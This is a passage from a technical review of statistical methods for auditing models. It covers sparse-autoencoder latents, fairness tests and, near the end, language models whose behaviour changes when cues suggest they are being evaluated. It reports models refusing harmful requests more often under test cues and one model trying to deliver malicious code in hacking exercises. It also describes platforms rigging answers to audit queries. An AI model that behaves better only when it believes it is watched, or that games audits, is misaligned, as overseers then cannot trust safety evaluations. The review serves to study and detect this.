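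Fan and colleagues also cover the coefficients of ordinary regression and of a corrected lasso, but not those of L1 logistic regression. The normal approximation requires enough active cases. Among 4,096 sentences, a latent active on 5% has about 200 active cases, but one active on 0.1% has about four.

*Knockoffs for the Mass* (Gimenez, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) gives an example where normally distributed copies fail. Its 30 features were drawn from a mixture of three normal distributions, each with its own correlations. Under a single normal distribution fitted to the whole dataset, the features were almost independent. Ten null features were correlated with the ten that mattered, but their copies were not, so logistic regression gave the null features much larger coefficients than their copies. The FDR was 56%, against a target of 20%. Copies drawn from a fitted mixture reduced it to 18%.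 Latents could easily have this structure. For example, two latents might be active together in plot summaries but not in verdicts.

An experiment with known null features would show which of these cases the SAE study resembles, but Enkhbayar did not run one. He relies instead on the difference in mean W between selected and rejected latents, which is 1.79 standard deviations. But the filter selects latents for their high W, so a large difference is guaranteed. If all 512 values were noise from a normal distribution, the top quarter would differ from the rest by about 2.7 standard deviations on the same measure.

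He also reports that a classifier trained on the latents and their copies labelled 77.4% of its own training sentences correctly. Ordinary linear regression with 1,024 columns and 4,096 sentences would get about 72% right even if the labels were random. The L1 penalty should lower the 72%, but only accuracy on new sentences would be good evidence that the classifier does better than chance.

A negative W means that a latent's knockoff copy got a larger coefficient than the latent itself. This probably happened by chance, because null latents produce negative values as often as positive ones. Selecting 129 latents at q = 0.1 with a threshold of 0.158 allows up to 11 values at or below −0.158. The paper interprets the most negative values, down to −0.445, as a sign of latents that are "actively misleading", but the five latents it lists are among those the procedure allows.

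The count of positive values is better evidence that some latents matter. If the copies were good and no latents predicted sentiment, about 256 of the 512 values would be positive, give or take 11. The study found 332. Either many latents predict sentiment or the copies are systematically worse than the originals, but the count doesn't show which.

### Conditional probing

An auditor who only wants to know what the activations encode has a simpler tool. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure how much the activations reveal about a property A beyond a baseline C. For example, A could be an applicant's gender and C the applicant's first name. They train one probe on C alone and another on C together with the activations, then subtract:

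gain = performance(C and activations) − performance(C)

The usual comparison trains the second probe on the activations alone. If the activations record gender only when the name is ambiguous, that probe will do worse than one trained on the name, and the auditor may conclude that the activations contain nothing of interest. Conditional probing instead measures what the activations add to the name.

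The activations are computed from the text, so if C were the whole text, they could add no information in the ordinary sense. Hewitt and colleagues therefore measure only the information that a chosen type of probe, such as a linear one, can extract. A layer can then add usable information by making a property of the text easier for the probe to read.

In ELMo, an older language model, the usual comparison gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech in the first layer above the word embeddings and 0.16 in the next. Using the embeddings as C raised the figures to 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss between the layers was information the embeddings already contained. For sentiment, conditioning made almost no difference. The gain is an estimate and has no false alarm rate, but an auditor could test it by comparing the two probes' errors on new texts. Even a large gain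 would show only that the model encodes A.

### What a sound version would need

The copies should have about as many zeros as the originals. *Variable Selection for Multi-Source Count Data with Controlled False Discovery Rate* (2024) makes knockoffs for counts with many zeros, such as counts of different gut bacteria. It fits a separate distribution with extra zeros to each feature, then joins the distributions with a Gaussian copula, which converts values to normally distributed scores, models the correlations between the scores and converts back. For SAE latents, the auditor would replace the count distribution with one for positive decimals. A single copula assumes the same pattern of correlation for all texts. If the pattern varies, the auditor could adapt the mixture method from Gimenez and colleagues, which assigns each row to a likely group and draws the copy from that group's distribution.

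The auditor can easily generate data for fitting the sampler by running the model on any amount of unlabelled text of the kind used in the audit.

R should come from the model. In the film review example, the auditor could ask the model for a verdict and record the log-odds of "positive" against "negative" as R. Nearly every active latent will then have some tiny effect on R, as Burns and colleagues warned for dense networks, so effect sizes matter more than the number of selected latents.

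Keeping every latent in C would probably also leave the test with almost no power. All 24,576 latents in GPT-2's SAE are computed from the same 768 numbers, so the other 24,575 would probably determine those numbers closely, and therefore the latent under test. It seems better to test groups of related latents together, or to condition on a shorter list chosen for the audit.

An auditor can measure the FDR by choosing, say, 50 latents, generating artificial responses from those alone and running the whole procedure. Every other latent is then null, so the auditor can count the false findings. Gimenez and colleagues generated responses this way for three real datasets but could not estimate the FDR because they had no way to draw new rows. An auditor of a language model can repeat the experiment with new text each time.

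Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use connections inside the network as null comparisons. A circuit is a small subnetwork thought to perform a task. To test whether a circuit needs a particular connection, they add random paths to the circuit, remove one of the added connections at a time and record how much the output changes. These changes form a reference distribution for connections that they assume are irrelevant. Using this test, the researchers found unnecessary connections in two of the four previously discovered circuits they tested in trained language models.

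The reference distribution also has to match the question. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) measured how strongly the connections between latents concentrate on a few of them. The top 1% of latents received 42.7% of the total weight, 20 standard deviations above the average for shuffled connections. After further training with reinforcement learning, the figure was practically the same, at 42.9%. A researcher who had compared only the later model with shuffled connections might have wrongly attributed the concentration to reinforcement learning.

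### Ablation and steering

Once a screen has produced a list of latents, the auditor can test directly whether the model uses them by changing them and running the rest of the model. Ablation subtracts the latents' contribution from the activations, while steering adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show that the features that predict a property can differ greatly from the features a model uses. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly and used a probe that separated true from false statements almost perfectly (AUC 0.98). They ranked 16,384 latents by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in that latent. Only 12 latents appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. They then ablated sets of 16 latents.

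| Ablated | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| 16 latents high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips do not reflect general damage. The probe-aligned latents also made up more of the activations than the latents high in both rankings (13.9% of their length against 5.7%), so the amount removed does not explain the difference. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other, the gap was smaller. Ablating latents high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, against 8.5% for latents that ranked high only for the probe. Probes can still help find latents that matter. Selecting latents by both their alignment with the probe and how active they were flipped 17.6% of answers.

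An auditor could turn this into a test by ablating the selected latents and many random sets of the same size, then computing a p-value as in the CRT. The random sets should match the selected set in activity, because most latents are inactive on any given prompt and ablating them changes nothing. The auditor should also run the test on texts that were not used to select the latents.

A failed ablation is weaker evidence than a successful one. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the "cryptographic keys" latent, the number of correct answers on the 45 prompts about keys went from three to two, so the latent alone does not explain the failures. But several latents may cause the failures together, or the failures may arise in an earlier layer. In four of five runs with different prompts, another latent ranked first. *Many Are My Names* (2026) adds that a model can recover the same information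 from other words in the text, so ablating a latent at one position understates its role. The paper therefore steers each latent in both directions.

The effect of steering depends heavily on the dose. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a 2026 paper on truth probes, a probe read the truth perfectly from a model's activations, but small doses along the probe's direction never made the model answer a rival truthfully in 1,000 attempts per dose. The model never did so without steering either, so the experiment could have detected only an increase. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, a large dose did have an effect. A dose of 500 along a group of latents produced none of the behaviour under study on three unrelated prompts, about a recipe, an engine and a tyre, but a dose of 1,000 produced it in 53% to 73% of responses. The latents can therefore cause the behaviour, but the model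 may never activate them that strongly by itself.

Like shuffling, setting a latent to zero can create activations that the model never produces. An auditor with a good sampler can instead redraw the latent from its distribution given the other latents, then run the rest of the model. Redrawing each of 512 latents once for each of 4,096 sentences takes about 2.1 million runs. That is feasible for a model as small as Pythia-70M, and the auditor could then skip the knockoffs. For a large model with long transcripts, the auditor could first use knockoffs to narrow the list of latents to redraw.

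## Audits for protected attributes

Before an auditor can test whether a model uses race or gender, someone has to decide what else it may use. Suppose a mortgage lender's model turns down most applicants from certain postcodes, where most residents are Black. The model may well pass if the conditioning set C includes the postcode, but it will fail if C leaves the postcode out, even if the lender avoids those postcodes because the houses flood. An auditor can report both results, but which of them matters is a legal and moral question.

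US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which is applying a neutral rule that harms one group more and that the lender or employer cannot justify. European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. An unconditional test looks for possible disparate impact. A test with only permitted features in C comes closer to testing for disparate treatment, but it will also reject if the model uses a proxy that is not among the permitted features, even if the model never received the attribute. A model that passes the second test may still break the law if the lender or employer cannot justify using the features in C.

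Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, sets a stricter standard: a model's internal logic may not depend on group membership, even through proxies. To test this, he computes the Shapley values of the features for every decision and trains a second classifier to guess the protected attribute from them. The model fails if this classifier beats chance. The method can catch a model that marks women up for one feature and down for another, so that the final decisions look equal. But C is in effect empty, meaning that no feature counts as legitimate, so the method also flags the earlier example of a model that shortlists everyone with a safety certificate, which 60% of the men and 30% of the women hold. The certificate's Shapley value shows who has one, and with equal numbers of men and women this is enough to guess gender correctly 65% of the time.

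### Conditioning on the true outcome

To avoid arguing over which features to condition on, an auditor can condition on the true outcome, such as whether someone would do the job well or repay the loan. Equalized odds requires the model's output R to be independent of the protected attribute A given that outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, this means the acceptance rate among suitable people must be the same in every group, and so must the rate among unsuitable people.

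Take the certificate model again, with 100 men and 100 women. Suppose 80% of people with the certificate and 20% of people without it would do the job well, whatever their gender.

| Applicants compared | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 30% |
| With the certificate | 100% | 100% |
| Without the certificate | 0% | 0% |
| Would do the job well | 86% | 63% |
| Would not do the job well | 27% | 10% |

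The model doesn't use gender, so it passes a test with the certificate in C. It violates equalized odds because 37% of the capable women lack a certificate, compared with 14% of the capable men. To satisfy equalized odds here, the employer would have to either ignore both gender and the certificate or use gender, for example by shortlisting all the women with a certificate, 79% of the men with one, and 13% of the women without one. An equalized-odds test therefore checks whether a model's mistakes fall evenly on the groups, not whether the model uses A.

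The test is easier than most in this field because C, the outcome, is a single variable. If the outcome is yes or no, the auditor can shuffle A within the two outcome groups and needs no sampler. A continuous outcome is harder, especially with several protected attributes. Lai and Guan (2024), in *Flexible Fairness Learning via Inverse Conditional Permutation*, use data on 1,994 US communities, where the outcome is the rate of violent crime and A consists of the percentages of Black, Hispanic and Asian residents. The conditional permutation test from Berrett and colleagues would require the joint distribution of these percentages given the crime rate. Lai and Guan observe that reordering A while the outcomes stay fixed produces the same pairs as applying the inverse reordering to the outcomes while A stays fixed. They can therefore calculate the odds of each reordering from a model of the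 outcome given A, which has to predict only one number.

They acknowledge that the test is only as reliable as that model. Their p-value formula adds one to the numerator and denominator, but as printed it counts the copies whose statistic is no larger than the real one. If the statistic grows with dependence, as theirs does, the test will have almost no power unless the auditor reverses the inequality.

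Testing attributes separately can miss disparities that appear when they are tested together. Suppose a model shortlists 60% of Black men and of White women but 30% of White men and of Black women, and the four groups are equally large. The rate is then 45% for each race and for each gender, so separate tests for race and gender would find no disparity.

The main practical difficulty is measuring the outcome. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job, and records of reoffending depend on where the police patrol.

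### CONDOR: auditing a ranking from the record

Ferrara and colleagues designed CONDOR for rankings that the auditor cannot query. In this method, C is the set of task-relevant features and A is the set of protected attributes.

1. For every pair of people, compute how similar they are in C, in A and in rank (R). The similarity is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they differ. With n people, this gives three n × n tables, K_C, K_A and K_R.
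2. Remove what C explains. Compute M = I − K_C(K_C + nεI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and ε is a small constant (0.001 by default), and replace K_A with M K_A M and K_R with M K_R M. This is the equivalent, for similarities, of subtracting the predicted values of A and R.
3. Convert the remaining similarities into distances, and centre the two tables of distances so that every row and column averages zero. Call the results D_A and D_R.
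4. Compute the distance correlation, Σ D_A D_R / √(Σ D_A² × Σ D_R²), where the sums run over all pairs. It is large if people who still differ in A also tend to differ in rank.
5. Run a CRT with this score as the statistic and 1,000 redraws from a fitted model of A given C.

Because the score uses similarities, it can detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. The computation time grows with the cube of n, so doubling the number of people makes it about eight times as long.

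Steps 3 and 4 add less than they seem to, because centring the distances gives back the centred similarities multiplied by −2, and the factor cancels in the ratio. By the paper's formulas, the score therefore equals the normalised statistic of kernel conditional independence (KCI), an older test used as one of the baselines. The tests differ in how they compute the p-value. KCI approximates the null distribution with a large-sample formula, while CONDOR uses a CRT. If the two disagree in an experiment, the cause must be the calibration or the software settings.

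The score also averages over C, so opposite biases can cancel, as they can in the GCM.

### The 2×2 table

Together with the unconditional test that Ferrara and colleagues run alongside it, CONDOR has four possible outcomes:

| | Independent given C | Dependent given C |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditionally independent | No influence | Causally impossible |
| Unconditionally dependent | Indirect influence | Direct influence |

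The table is derived from three assumptions: C affects the ranking, the ranking does not affect C, and nothing affects A. The stated reason for the first is that the ranking system has no information besides C and the forbidden A.

The "impossible" combination can occur. Suppose women score five points higher than men on an entrance test, and a university takes five points off every woman's score before ranking the applicants. Men and women then have the same distribution of ranks, but women rank below men with the same test score. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that causal paths never cancel. An auditor who gets this combination should investigate it, since an institution that wants equal numbers might discriminate in this way.

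The "direct influence" cell depends on the claim that the system had no information beyond the auditor's record. This claim is false if, for example, a recruiter also read application letters that are missing from the record.

### What the experiments show

The first experiments used artificial data on 1,000 people, with a parameter β for the share of the ranking score that came directly from A. CONDOR gave high p-values when β was zero and low or borderline ones when it was positive. KCI rejected a true null hypothesis in two settings, and partial distance correlation rejected the null in nearly all settings.

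A second parameter controlled how closely C was related to A. The paper says in one place that the parameter's maximum value makes C independent of A, and in another that it makes C contain all the information in A. If the second description is right, no valid test could detect an influence at that value, yet the paper praises CONDOR for detecting one at every value.

Ferrara and colleagues then took real features from two well-known datasets and mixed their own rankings. COMPAS has records of 6,172 criminal defendants, and Adult has census records of 48,842 people. The rankings combined a merit score predicted from C with a score predicted from A, again in proportions set by β. CONDOR, KCI and partial distance correlation all rejected more strongly as β rose. As a control, the researchers replaced A with random noise. CONDOR gave high p-values throughout, while both KCI and partial distance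 correlation rejected. A test that finds a ranking dependent on noise is of no use to an auditor, so this is the best evidence for calibrating with a CRT. (It assumes that the rankings were still mixed from the real attributes, which the description leaves open.)

For COMPAS, every method returned "no influence" when β was below 0.5. A contributed directly to the score whenever β was above zero, so the results for β between 0 and 0.5 were missed detections, although Ferrara and colleagues call them correct. Perhaps the score predicted from A varied too little between people to change many ranks.

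The last experiment, on five datasets, is meant to show a real audit of an unknown system. The method classified most protected attributes as having no influence, and race in the Adult data as having a direct influence. But the "ranking" it audited was the column that people usually train models to predict, which in Adult records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Those incomes depended on far more than the 12 features in C. The finding means that race and income are still related among people with the same 12 features. Discrimination could explain this, but so could differences in schooling or local wages. Nobody knows the right answer for these datasets, so the experiment cannot validate the method.

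CONDOR's formula for the p-value leaves out the 1 usually added to the numerator and denominator. With 1,000 redraws, this raises the false alarm rate at the 5% level only to 5.1%, but it also allows a p-value of exactly zero. More importantly, Ferrara and colleagues report p-values for individual settings but no rejection rates over many datasets where the null hypothesis is true. An auditor should therefore measure the false alarm rate on artificial rankings before relying on CONDOR.

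### Summaries of parliamentary speeches

Simnacher and colleagues audited summaries of German parliamentary speeches, which required holding entire speeches fixed. A is the speaker's gender or party group (one of seven), R is the summary and C is the speech. Two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, wrote summaries of three or four sentences, with instructions to be objective. With Gemma, the tests used 50,839 speeches for gender and 53,978 for party. With Qwen, they used slightly fewer.

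The researchers embedded the speeches and summaries and applied the PCM, whose statistic should follow a standard normal distribution under the null hypothesis, so a value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level. They took one set of embeddings from four general-purpose encoders and another from classifiers they had trained on more than 100,000 other speeches and their summaries to predict the speaker's gender or party.

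| Embedding of speech | Embedding of summary | Gemma, gender | Gemma, party | Qwen, gender | Qwen, party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | General | 24.7 | 34.7 | 34.1 | 51.3 |
| General and learned | General and learned | 4.2 | 11.9 | 5.5 | 18.3 |
| General and learned | Learned | 3.5 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 17.5 |
| Learned | Learned | 4.6 | 12.7 | 6.0 | 20.0 |

All 16 tests rejected the null hypothesis, and the largest p-value was 0.0002. With only the general encoders, the gender statistic for Gemma was 24.7. An auditor who stopped there would have reported overwhelming evidence of bias, but adding the learned embeddings cut the statistic to 4.2. A richer embedding of the summary should make a real dependence easier to detect, so the drop must come from the richer embedding of the speech. Most of the first result was therefore probably a false dependence, due to information about gender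 in the speech that the general encoders had missed.

Simnacher and colleagues discuss four other explanations for what remains. The first is that even the combined embedding of the speech is insufficient. They reply that adding the general encoders to the learned one barely changed the results, which suggests that little is missing. That inference holds only if the encoders do not all miss the same thing. One such omission is quite plausible in German, because a summary that mentions the speaker may have to use *Redner* for a man or *Rednerin* for a woman. If Gemma, with 12 billion parameters, detects hints of gender in a speech that a classifier with 134 million parameters misses, the noun will reveal more about gender than the embedding does, though no more than the speech does. Replacing such nouns before the test would show how much they matter.

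The simulations roughly indicate how large this bias could be. The 38% false alarm rate with a learned embedding and three general ones corresponds to a statistic that averages about 1.3 instead of 0 with 10,000 speeches. The bias grows with the square root of the sample size, so it would be about 3.0 with 50,839 speeches. The last three gender results for Gemma, between 3.5 and 4.6, are not far above this. The worst conditioning set in the simulations, with 86% false alarms, would give a bias of about 6.3 in the party sample, where the smallest result is 10.7.

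The second explanation is that the regressions inside the PCM fitted badly because they had to estimate up to 1,888 coefficients from about 26,000 speeches. Simnacher and colleagues point out that the statistics did not increase with the number of coefficients, and that the test stayed calibrated in simulations with fewer speeches per coefficient. These seem good reasons to doubt this explanation, although real attributes may depend on the embeddings in less simple ways than the simulated ones did.

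Third, the dependence could come from the encoders instead of the summarising models. The general encoders may have seen the speeches during training, and the learned ones were trained on other speeches by the same people. The agreement between the Gemma and Qwen results does not rule this out, because both analyses used the same encoders. Training the classifiers on one set of speakers and testing them on another would remove part of this problem.

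The fourth explanation is that the speeches are not independent. The full collection has about 275,000 speeches but only 4,030 speakers, and a speaker's gender and style hardly change from one speech to the next. The PCM treats every speech as independent, so its standard error may be too small. If the true standard error were three times as large, none of the last three gender results for Gemma would be significant. The corresponding party results would lose significance only if it were more than six times as large. To address this, the auditor could add up each speaker's contributions and calculate the standard error from the differences between speakers.

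The evidence about party is therefore hard to dismiss, but an insufficient embedding and repeated speakers could together explain the gender result. Simnacher and colleagues suspect that the models memorised speeches during training. Thams and Lundborg treat the weights as fixed, which would make all 16 rejections false alarms. Speeches that new members of parliament gave after the developers had collected their training data would be a useful control. The null hypothesis should be true for these speeches on either view, so frequent rejections would reveal a fault in the method.

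Even a correct rejection would not show that the summaries treat women or any party unfairly. The test measures neither the size nor the direction of the difference, and summaries could reveal a speaker's party without being more critical of one party than another. An auditor worried about unfair treatment should choose an R that measures it, such as how critical the summary is.

### When the developer wants to pass

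A developer who knows which statistic the auditor will use can discriminate in ways it does not detect. *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence* (Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri, 2026) gives an example of a university with two departments, shown here for 150 applicants.

| | Group 1 applying | Group 1 admitted | Group 2 applying | Group 2 admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 10 | 5 | 90 | 0 |
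| Department 2 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Group 2's admission rate is 50 points lower in the first department and 100 points higher in the second, which is half the size, so the average gap weighted by size is exactly zero. With the graduation rates in the example, 83% of the students admitted under this policy graduate, while a policy that treats both groups alike within each department cannot get above 50%. Offsetting gaps like these can arise without anyone intending them. Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri show that an optimiser that only has to keep the average gap at zero will almost always produce them when the constraint worsens the best result it can achieve.

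The GCM would still have some power here, because it gives less weight to a department where 90% of applicants belong to one group. A developer who knew this could make the gaps cancel under the GCM's weights instead. The auditor can best guard against this by testing each department separately or by using the PCM, which searches the data for such patterns.

A developer can also answer the auditor's queries differently from everyone else's. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) note that regulators currently have to tell platforms about an audit in advance. They study a platform that recognises all the audit queries and changes its answers until two groups have equal acceptance rates, while still giving its users the original model. Their fairness measure is unconditional, but conditioning would not help the auditor, because the platform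 could answer the queries with a model that receives only C and pass any valid conditional test at least 95% of the time.

To detect this, the auditor needs some idea of what honest answers look like. This does not help if the platform knows what the auditor expects, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore propose that the auditor collect a private set of cases with known correct answers, and become suspicious if the platform gets too many of them wrong.

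The analysis is geometric, with each possible set of answers represented as a point. The plausible sets form a ball of radius τ around the correct answers, where τ is the error the auditor will tolerate. The fair sets form a plane at distance δ from the centre of the ball. A dishonest platform moves from its real answers to the nearest point on the plane, and the auditor catches it if that point lies outside the ball. When δ equals τ, the plane only touches the ball, and detection is certain. When δ is zero, the correct answers show no gap between the groups, and detection is impossible. The analysis assumes that an honest model's error is always below τ, so the auditor never accuses an honest platform.

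In experiments with photographs of celebrities and US census data, platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Hiding a 20-point gap between two groups of 1,000 people requires changing only 200 of the 2,000 answers. If the platform changes the answers with the least certain predictions, its error rate hardly rises. As the number of queries grew to 5,000, the amount a platform could hide fell to zero in one of the four settings, which was recognising whether someone in a photograph is smiling. That task is easy enough that the auditor can insist on a low error rate. In the other three settings, some unfairness remained hidden however many queries the auditor made.

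A company may also change its model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, assume that the new model must repeat its answers on the audited cases but can do anything elsewhere. The company can widen the gap by accepting people it had rejected from the favoured group and rejecting people it had accepted from the other. If there are N such people, the auditor checks B cases and the larger group has s members, the company can always widen the gap by at least

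(N − B) / s

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group, and the audited model accepts 60% of one and 50% of the other. N is then 400 + 500 = 900. If the auditor checks 300 perfectly chosen cases, the company can still widen the gap by 60 percentage points, or by about 77 if the cases are chosen at random. The bound assumes a model flexible enough to memorise the audited answers, and the simpler models in Verma and colleagues' experiments did not reach it. Applicants who arrive after the audit are a bigger problem in practice, because the auditor cannot have checked any of them.

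Audits of past decisions avoid some of this, because the company has already given those answers to real people. But the company usually supplies the data and can tamper with it. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines how well statistical tests can detect when a company has altered the distribution of its data to look fair. An auditor who has estimated the distribution of A given C from an independent source already has one such test. If a company deletes rejected women from the data, the share of women among applicants with a given value of C will be lower than the estimate predicts.

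## Tests for whether behaviour depends on evaluation cues

A language model may behave differently in a test, like a platform that recognises an auditor's queries, even if its developer doesn't intend it to. An evaluation cue is anything in a model's input that could indicate it is being tested, such as a sentence announcing the test or an obviously made-up company name. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests when a cue is present and 80% without one. A developer who tests it only on prompts with cues will expect it to comply with 5% of harmful requests, but in ordinary use it will comply with 20%.

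Cues also make it hard to tell whether newer models are safer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises at the UK AI Security Institute and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to people unconnected with the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But Mythos 5 reasoned that it might be in a test of alignment in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the drop came from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

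### Saying, encoding and acting

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for three different measurements: whether the model states, in its answer or written reasoning, that it is being tested; whether a probe on the model's activations can distinguish tests from ordinary use; and whether the model's behaviour changes when someone adds or removes a cue. Only the third can show that the behaviour, R, depends on the cue, A, given the rest of the prompt, C.

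*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what probes detected in six open models with what the models said. The researchers built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "a real user" or "an AI evaluator", then tested whether it could separate real user chats from the prompts of MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUC was above 0.7 for every model. But when a judge model scored 3,000 answers from each model for awareness of being tested, from 0 (no sign) to 3 (strategic adaptation), at least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0.

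The probe also failed to predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation between the two scores was below 0.19 in absolute value at every layer, and for four of the six models the peak was no higher than for random directions. However, the correlations could not have been large because so few answers mentioned a test. If 6% of answers score above zero, even a probe that ranked all of them ahead of the rest would have an answer-level correlation of only about 0.41. For the model with the fewest such answers, 0.17%, the maximum is about 0.07.

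User chats and benchmark prompts also differ in topic, style and length, which may explain some of the probe's success. Heidari and colleagues think these differences are unlikely to explain much, because their 16 pairs held style and content fixed. They also steered four of the models towards the "evaluation" end of the probe's direction. This raised the average score for mentioning a test by up to 1.5 points in one model and by about 0.7 and 0.2 in two others, while the fourth responded irregularly. So the direction influences what some models write about tests, but the experiment does not show whether it influences safety, because the researchers did not score the answers for honesty.

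A model's statements about being evaluated are no substitute for a behavioural test. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how a model's own values bias its answers, found less bias in answers whose reasoning mentioned an evaluation. This comparison may be confounded, because models may mention evaluations mostly on prompts where they would have shown little bias anyway. The researchers also reran the experiment with a sentence at the start of every prompt saying that it was part of a model evaluation. Bias fell greatly, which is much better evidence that behaviour depends on evaluation cues, because the rest of each prompt was the same.

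### Assigning the cue at random

In most of the audits described so far, the auditor had to estimate the distribution of A given C, and errors in the estimate could cause false alarms. An auditor who writes the test prompts can avoid this problem by tossing a coin for each task to decide whether to add the cue. The probability of a cue is then exactly one half for every task, so C can be the whole of the remaining prompt, however long, and needs no embedding. For each redraw in the CRT, the auditor tosses the coins again. The guaranteed false alarm rate then holds exactly, provided that nobody discards runs because of their results. Whoever labels the responses should not see the cue, since it could influence the labels.

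The probability can differ from one half, as long as the auditor chose it. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions in which the tag "(Reward: 5)" always marked the correct option. In testing, they moved the tag to a wrong option picked at random. Even with only three wrong options, a model that ignored the tag would choose the tagged option at most a third of the time on average. The fine-tuned models chose it on 97% to 100% of questions. Without tags, they still answered 72% to 78% of questions correctly, so a test that left the tags out would have missed the dependence. A safety test in which every prompt contains the same cue cannot detect dependence on that cue either, because A never varies.

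The auditor can gain power by running every task twice, once with the cue and once without. Suppose the behaviour differs between the two versions on 40 tasks, and the version with the cue is safer on 28 of them. If the cue makes no difference, either version is equally likely to be the safer one on each of these tasks, so a redraw is equivalent to tossing 40 fair coins. The probability of 28 or more heads is 0.0083, and doubling it gives an exact two-sided p-value of about 0.017. This CRT is the same as the much older exact McNemar test.

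Tasks on which both versions behave alike do not affect the p-value, but they do affect the effect size. The tasks on which the cue made behaviour safer outnumber those on which it made behaviour less safe by 16. That is a shift of 8 percentage points in an audit of 200 tasks, but only 0.8 percentage points in an audit of 2,000.

Running the same task many times does not make up for having few tasks. Suppose the 40 differing pairs had come from only four tasks, with ten pairs each, and the version with the cue was safer in 10, 10, 8 and 0 of them. The total is again 28 and the p-value is again 0.017, which is still valid evidence that the cue matters on at least one of these four tasks. But the cue's effect may depend on how these tasks are worded, and repeated runs use the same wording. To support a claim about tasks in general, the auditor has to count each task once. The version with the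 cue was safer on three of the four tasks, which gives a p-value of 0.63.

If a model is deterministic, one changed response proves that its behaviour on that task depends on the cue. The McNemar test then tests whether changes towards safer behaviour are more common than changes away from it across the kind of tasks the auditor sampled.

Like Yang and colleagues with their paraphrases, the auditor also needs a baseline for harmless changes in wording, here a sentence of similar length that does not suggest a test. Such sentences are easy to get wrong. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, a study of misleading hints, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) used "This question was selected from an evaluation set" as their neutral sentence. With unusable answers counted as errors, accuracy was 49.2% without this sentence and would be about 47.2% with it, so the sentence may have lowered accuracy by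 two points. The paper reports 49.9% with the sentence, but that figure does not count unusable answers as errors.

### Five cues in six languages

*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment with inserted cues. Four open models received 199 harmful and 200 benign requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Each model received every request under five conditions, for a total of 47,880 responses. R was whether the model refused, as labelled by a judge model that did not see the condition. The baseline condition used only the standard opening line. The table shows how much the refusal rate changed from the baseline in the other four conditions, in percentage points, averaged over models and languages.

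| Text added to the prompt | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that responses are logged for service quality | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Notice that the AI safety team reviews the logs | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| Machine-style tag naming a red-team safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| Explicit statement that this is a formal safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

With the explicit statement, refusals of harmful requests rose in all 24 combinations of model and language. The rise was significant in 23 of them under McNemar tests, after correction for multiple testing. For example, the model Gemma refused 32 of the English requests only when the statement was present, and none only when it was absent. The exception was Gemma in Telugu, where it already refused 91.5% of harmful requests in the baseline condition, so its refusal rate had little room to rise. The average rise was 10.6 points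 in English and 14.4 in the five Indian languages.

Garg and colleagues did not treat repeated responses as independent. Two responses to the same harmful request had a correlation of about 0.45, even after allowing for model, language and condition. The 23,874 usable responses to harmful requests therefore estimate an overall refusal rate only about as precisely as 440 independent responses would.

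The 13.8 points may overstate how much the models react to being in a test. The explicit statement also warns that unsafe responses will count as safety failures, and a model might refuse more after such a warning even if it thought the conversation was real. The two notices about logging make a better comparison, because neither mentions a test or an evaluation. The refusal rate for harmful requests was 4.6 points higher with the notice about the safety team than with the one about service quality (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 5.7). The difference was positive in all 24 combinations but significant in only four, since each had just 199 requests. This comparison is also imperfect, because the safety team's notice mentions compliance with usage policies, and companies review logs of ordinary conversations too.

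The effect of the service-quality notice is less certain than that of the explicit statement. In a subset of 7,200 responses to harmful and benign requests, the notice's estimated effect on harmful requests was 2.9 points using the main judge's labels and 0.7 points using a second judge's labels, with an interval from −2.0 to 3.6 for the second estimate. For the explicit statement, the estimates were 16.2 points using the main judge's labels and 13.7 using the second's.

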